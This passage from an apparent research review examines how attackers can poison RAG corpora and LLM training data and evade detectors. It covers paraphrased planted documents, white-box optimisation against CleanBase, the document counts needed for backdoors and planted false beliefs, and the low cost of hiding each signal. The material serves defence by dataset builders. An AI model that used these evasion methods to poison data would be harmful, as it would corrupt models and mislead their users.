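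### Attackers who know the detector

Jin and colleagues tested CleanBase, which flags groups of three or more very similar documents, against two attackers who had adapted to it. The first knew how the detector works but not its settings, and adapted the black-box PoisonedRAG attack by having a language model reword the planted documents to make them less alike. The second knew everything, including the embedding model, and adapted the white-box version by optimising the documents directly against the detector. The table gives averages over the six collections.

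| | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|
| Planted documents missed, original attack | 5.7% | 34.2% |
| Planted documents missed, adapted attack | 20.3% | 96.1% |
| Attack success without the detector, original | 52.7% | 48.8% |
| Attack success without the detector, adapted | 46.8% | 38.7% |
| Attack success with the detector, adapted | 20.0% | 37.3% |

The adapted white-box attack succeeded nearly as often with CleanBase as without it, but adapting the attack to evade the detector had already lowered its success rate by ten percentage points. CleanBase still cut the black-box attack's success rate by more than half.

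Jin and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to accept a lower success rate to be harder to detect. The white-box results support this fairly well, but the black-box results are less clear. Most of the 5.9-point drop in the black-box results comes from one small collection, SciFact, where success fell from 60% to 34%. In the other five collections, the average drop was under two points, and in two the adapted attack did slightly better than the original.

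An attacker can also avoid detection by planting fewer documents. CleanBase can't flag a group of only two, and on a collection of financial questions, the black-box attack still succeeded 29% of the time with two documents, compared with 42% with five.

Li, Guo and Xu ran similar tests on CoordGuard, which checks the few passages a chatbot has retrieved. Paraphrasing made the attack easier to detect, with an AUC of 0.926 compared with 0.804 for the standard attack, presumably because paraphrases of one text stay close in meaning. Weaker coordination between the passages made the attack harder to detect. The AUC fell to 0.690, and attacks succeeded 29.0% of the time with the detector and 55.0% without it. These tests used somewhat different set-ups, so only large differences between their results are informative.

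Three further tests compared attacks before and after a change, with the detector always deleting a group when it found one.

| Change to the attack | Success without the detector | Success with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing passages with low detector scores | 59.0% → 58.8% | 18.0% → 21.9% |
| Choosing passages for low scores and for success | 59% → 74% | 16.6% → 22.5% |
| Supporting the same claim with different arguments | 55.8% → 67.8% | 15.1% → 14.4% |

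None of these changes defeated the detector. But always deleting a group also loses many correct answers. The milder mode, which deletes only above a threshold, was easier to evade when the threshold was high. With a threshold that only 5% of honest questions exceed, choosing low-scoring passages cut the share of attacks that triggered a deletion from 33% to 13%. A lower threshold, which 20% of honest questions exceed, remained effective. This is a problem for searching a crawl, where even a 5% false positive rate would be far too high.

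The attackers in the CoordGuard tests only chose among ready-made passages. Unlike the white-box attacker in the CleanBase tests, they didn't optimise the text against the whole defended system, so CoordGuard may be less robust than it looks.

### Does varied text work less well?

In *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, Lee and Kim (2026) found that planted passages worked better when their wording varied. The idea of a trade-off assumes that similar documents work better, and there is reason to expect this in retrieval because every planted document has to match the same question. Lee and Kim gave a language model ten passages for each of 500 questions. Six were planted, two supported the correct answer and two were filler. The planted passages were either near-identical copies or varied texts making the same false claim.

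The model gave the attacker's answer to 4.0% of questions with the copies and 22.8% with the varied texts. A filter based on shared words caught every group of copies but none of the groups of varied texts. The copies still did damage, since the model answered only 16.4% of questions correctly, but it mostly declined to answer or gave a wrong answer other than the attacker's.

Comparing embeddings caught many of the varied groups, at a price that depended on the threshold.

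| Minimum similarity | Varied groups caught | Legitimate pairs on the same topic flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| 0.95 | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The middle setting is less reasonable than it looks because there are so many pairs. The 200,000 pages about pumps in the earlier example form about 20 billion pairs, and 1.8% of those is 360 million. The true number would probably be lower, because most pages about pumps have less in common than two passages on one narrow topic.

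Lee and Kim also tried a filter that flags text with a perplexity below 100, and it caught 99.0% of the varied groups. It would probably flag most web pages too, since the median perplexity of FineWeb pages in *Anti-AI in the Wild* was 42, although the two papers may have measured perplexity with different models.

A training document doesn't have to match a question, so campaigns should have even less reason to make their documents similar. The closest evidence comes from fine-tuning. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models trained on 40,000 synthetic documents, all written as if one false fact were true. The researchers kept the number of documents fixed and varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. With the fewest prompts, all the documents were paraphrases of a single text.

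Varying the documents made little difference when the researchers asked the model about the false fact directly, but it helped a lot on tests of whether the belief had spread to the model's other knowledge. An actor could therefore vary the documents without weakening the attack, and might strengthen it. This may not fully carry over to pretraining, where the planted documents are a tiny share of the data, but the agent backdoor of Hu and colleagues also worked with documents on varied topics.

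Other results in *Believe It or Not* suggest that a campaign can change its style, its format and the authorities it cites with little loss of effect, but probably has to keep making the same claim clearly. The researchers started with poor documents that were vague and sometimes contradicted the false story. Making them more consistent with the story, and more direct in stating it, substantially increased belief. Making them more realistic mattered much less, and the apparent credibility of the people and institutions named in them made almost no difference.

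The number of documents is also harder to reduce in training than in retrieval. In retrieval, when Li, Guo and Xu kept the question and the honest passages fixed, one planted passage succeeded 48.4% of the time, compared with 57.8% for three. In training, 250 documents planted the simple backdoor but 100 did not, and in *Believe It or Not* the false beliefs typically took hold between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. An actor targeting training data can therefore vary the documents more than one targeting retrieval, but needs more of them. For a dataset builder, this makes searching for a repeated claim across many domains safer than searching for repeated wording.

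### Changes in real operations

Poison Fountain, the service that feeds faulty text to crawlers, generates new text for each request. *Anti-AI in the Wild* collected 2,000 responses, and 98.0% were unique. A list of fingerprints from known output would therefore miss nearly all future output. The blogger's tarpit in the same study was much easier to recognise because it reused a small pool of pages, including one that appeared at 13 different addresses.

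Poison Fountain's developer also announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026, or about one every two weeks. Participating websites forward crawlers to the service, so a new version reaches all of them at once without any work by their owners. A single monthly crawl could contain text from two or three versions. New versions can fix faults or add subjects, so the number of versions alone doesn't prove that the developer was trying to avoid filters.

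Some signals remain after these changes. The service returns generated text for any address a crawler requests, even robots.txt, the file that lists pages crawlers should avoid. The text also imitates technical documentation, and users discuss the service in public.

The Pravda network changed by adding sites. VIGINUM listed 193 in 2024, and a year later the American Sunlight Project examined 108 new domains and subdomains. An old blocklist of full site names would miss the additions. But some of the network's sites are subdomains of news-pravda.com, and a single blocklist entry for that domain covers all of those subdomains. An operator trying to avoid blocklists would be unlikely to set up sites this way, so the additions look more like growth than evasion.

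Removing TigerWeb's logo and email address from the live sites looks more like concealment. It took almost no effort, but it came too late, because investigators could still read archived copies of the old pages.

The evidence from social media is more indirect. The Twitter studies score each operation as a whole, so they show little about how one operator reacts to being caught. The known operations apparently made little effort to imitate ordinary users' posting times, but Twitter may have caught only the ones that didn't adapt, and undetected ones may adapt more.

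### The cost of hiding each signal

Generating varied text is cheap. The 40,000 documents in *Believe It or Not* cost about $80 to generate with one commercial model and $16 with a smaller one, so 250 documents of the same length would cost between 10 and 50 cents. Registering 250 domains would cost more, at $2,500 a year assuming $10 each, plus the work of preventing them from being linked to each other. The table compares the cost of hiding each signal on domains the actor owns and in comments on other people's sites.

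| Signal | Cost on owned domains | Cost in other people's comments | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Under a dollar for 250 documents | Similarly low | Names and details that every version needs |
| Meaning | Probably a weaker effect, if the claim becomes vague | The same, but the surrounding page already obscures the claim | The repeated claim |
| Timing | Delay, and some pages may miss the crawl | Delay | A rough interval between captures |
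| Links | Low, but the pages bring fewer visitors | None, if the comment needs no link | On owned domains, the link that led the crawler there |
| Ownership | Money and continuing care for every domain | None | Old mistakes in archived pages |
| Age | Waiting, or buying expired domains | None | Sudden changes of subject or owner |

People often argue for combining signals because a campaign then has to hide all of them, which takes resources for each one. Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disinformation*, a survey of detection methods for social networks, recommend something similar, but because intent usually can't be verified directly. They propose accumulating evidence about content, accounts and coordination instead of relying on one indicator. They also ask whether those involved disclose what they are doing, since parody and open advocacy can otherwise look like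 manipulation.

Whether a campaign has to hide every signal depends on how the builder combines them. Suppose the builder runs six independent checks, one for each signal in the table, and each wrongly flags 0.1% of the 33.1 million domains in a crawl. A campaign that hides nothing would fail all six.

| Checks a domain must fail to be flagged | Innocent domains flagged | Signals the campaign must hide |
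|---|---|---|
| At least one | about 198,000 | 6 |
| At least two | about 500 | 5 |
| At least three | fewer than 1 | 4 |

If the checks were independent, requiring two of them would remove nearly all the false alarms and still force the campaign to hide five signals. They aren't independent, so the real numbers would be much worse. The argument is still fairly sound for domains the campaign owns, because hiding ownership takes constant care and one slip can help expose a network, as the AdSense code did in the *PAPERWALL* case.

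The argument is much weaker for third-party injection. Varying the text hides shared wording with almost no effort, and posting on other people's sites removes the actor's links, ownership and domain age as signals in one step. Only meaning and timing are left to check. Crawl timing is so imprecise that a campaign might well pass the timing check without trying. A rule that requires two failed checks would then miss the campaign, because it could fail only the check on meaning.

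The drawback of injection is the volume it requires. At the HalfLife rates, an actor has to post about 6,500 comments, all carrying the claim, for 250 to survive filtering. Graf and colleagues found that 85.2% of the pages with comments used WordPress, so if WordPress sites widely required accounts or limited how fast one visitor can post, injection would become harder on most pages with comments.

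A dataset builder can also act without identifying a campaign. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments during text extraction, filtering them separately, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Removing recognised comments works however well the actor has disguised them, but it also removes honest discussion, including forum answers that may not exist anywhere else.

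### Should builders publish their detection rules?

Open datasets such as FineWeb and those behind the Olmo models are published with their sources and filtering tools. Graf and colleagues warn that an attacker could use this information to get more text through, but they say it is still unclear how much it would help. They tried tuning comments to the public filters and found no significant gain. That result is reassuring only for comments, because a domain owner controls the whole page.

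The CleanBase results suggest that attackers gain more from knowing a detector's exact settings than from knowing its general method. Knowing how the detector works raised the miss rate by about 15 percentage points, while knowing everything raised it by about 62. The comparison is imperfect because the two attackers started from different attacks and the second also knew the retrieval system. Still, it gives some reason to publish a method while keeping the exact embedding model and threshold private.

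Keeping a dataset and its filters secret gives attackers less information, but it also means nobody outside the company can check whether the defences work or whether they remove honest publishers. A newspaper in a small language, for example, can't contest a rule it doesn't know about. Outsiders were able to find the Nepenthes page in FineWeb, and to measure how much state media the dataset contains, because anyone can download it. Graf and colleagues could estimate the risk from comments because the Olmo 3 filters are public.

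Secret rules may also leak through the data. Anyone can compare a published dataset made from Common Crawl with the original crawl and see which pages are missing. This gives an attacker feedback only once per release, after the filtering is finished, whereas public detection code lets them test as many drafts as they like beforehand. A builder who keeps the rules secret can make that feedback less useful by changing the settings between releases.

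A reasonable compromise is to publish the data, the kinds of signal used and the measured error rates, but withhold the current thresholds, embedding model and list of watched subjects until the next release. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the newest dataset exactly until then, which is a loss for research. Rules that work even when everyone knows them, such as removing comments or limiting the number of pages from one operator, can be public from the start, although the limit still depends on recognising the operator.
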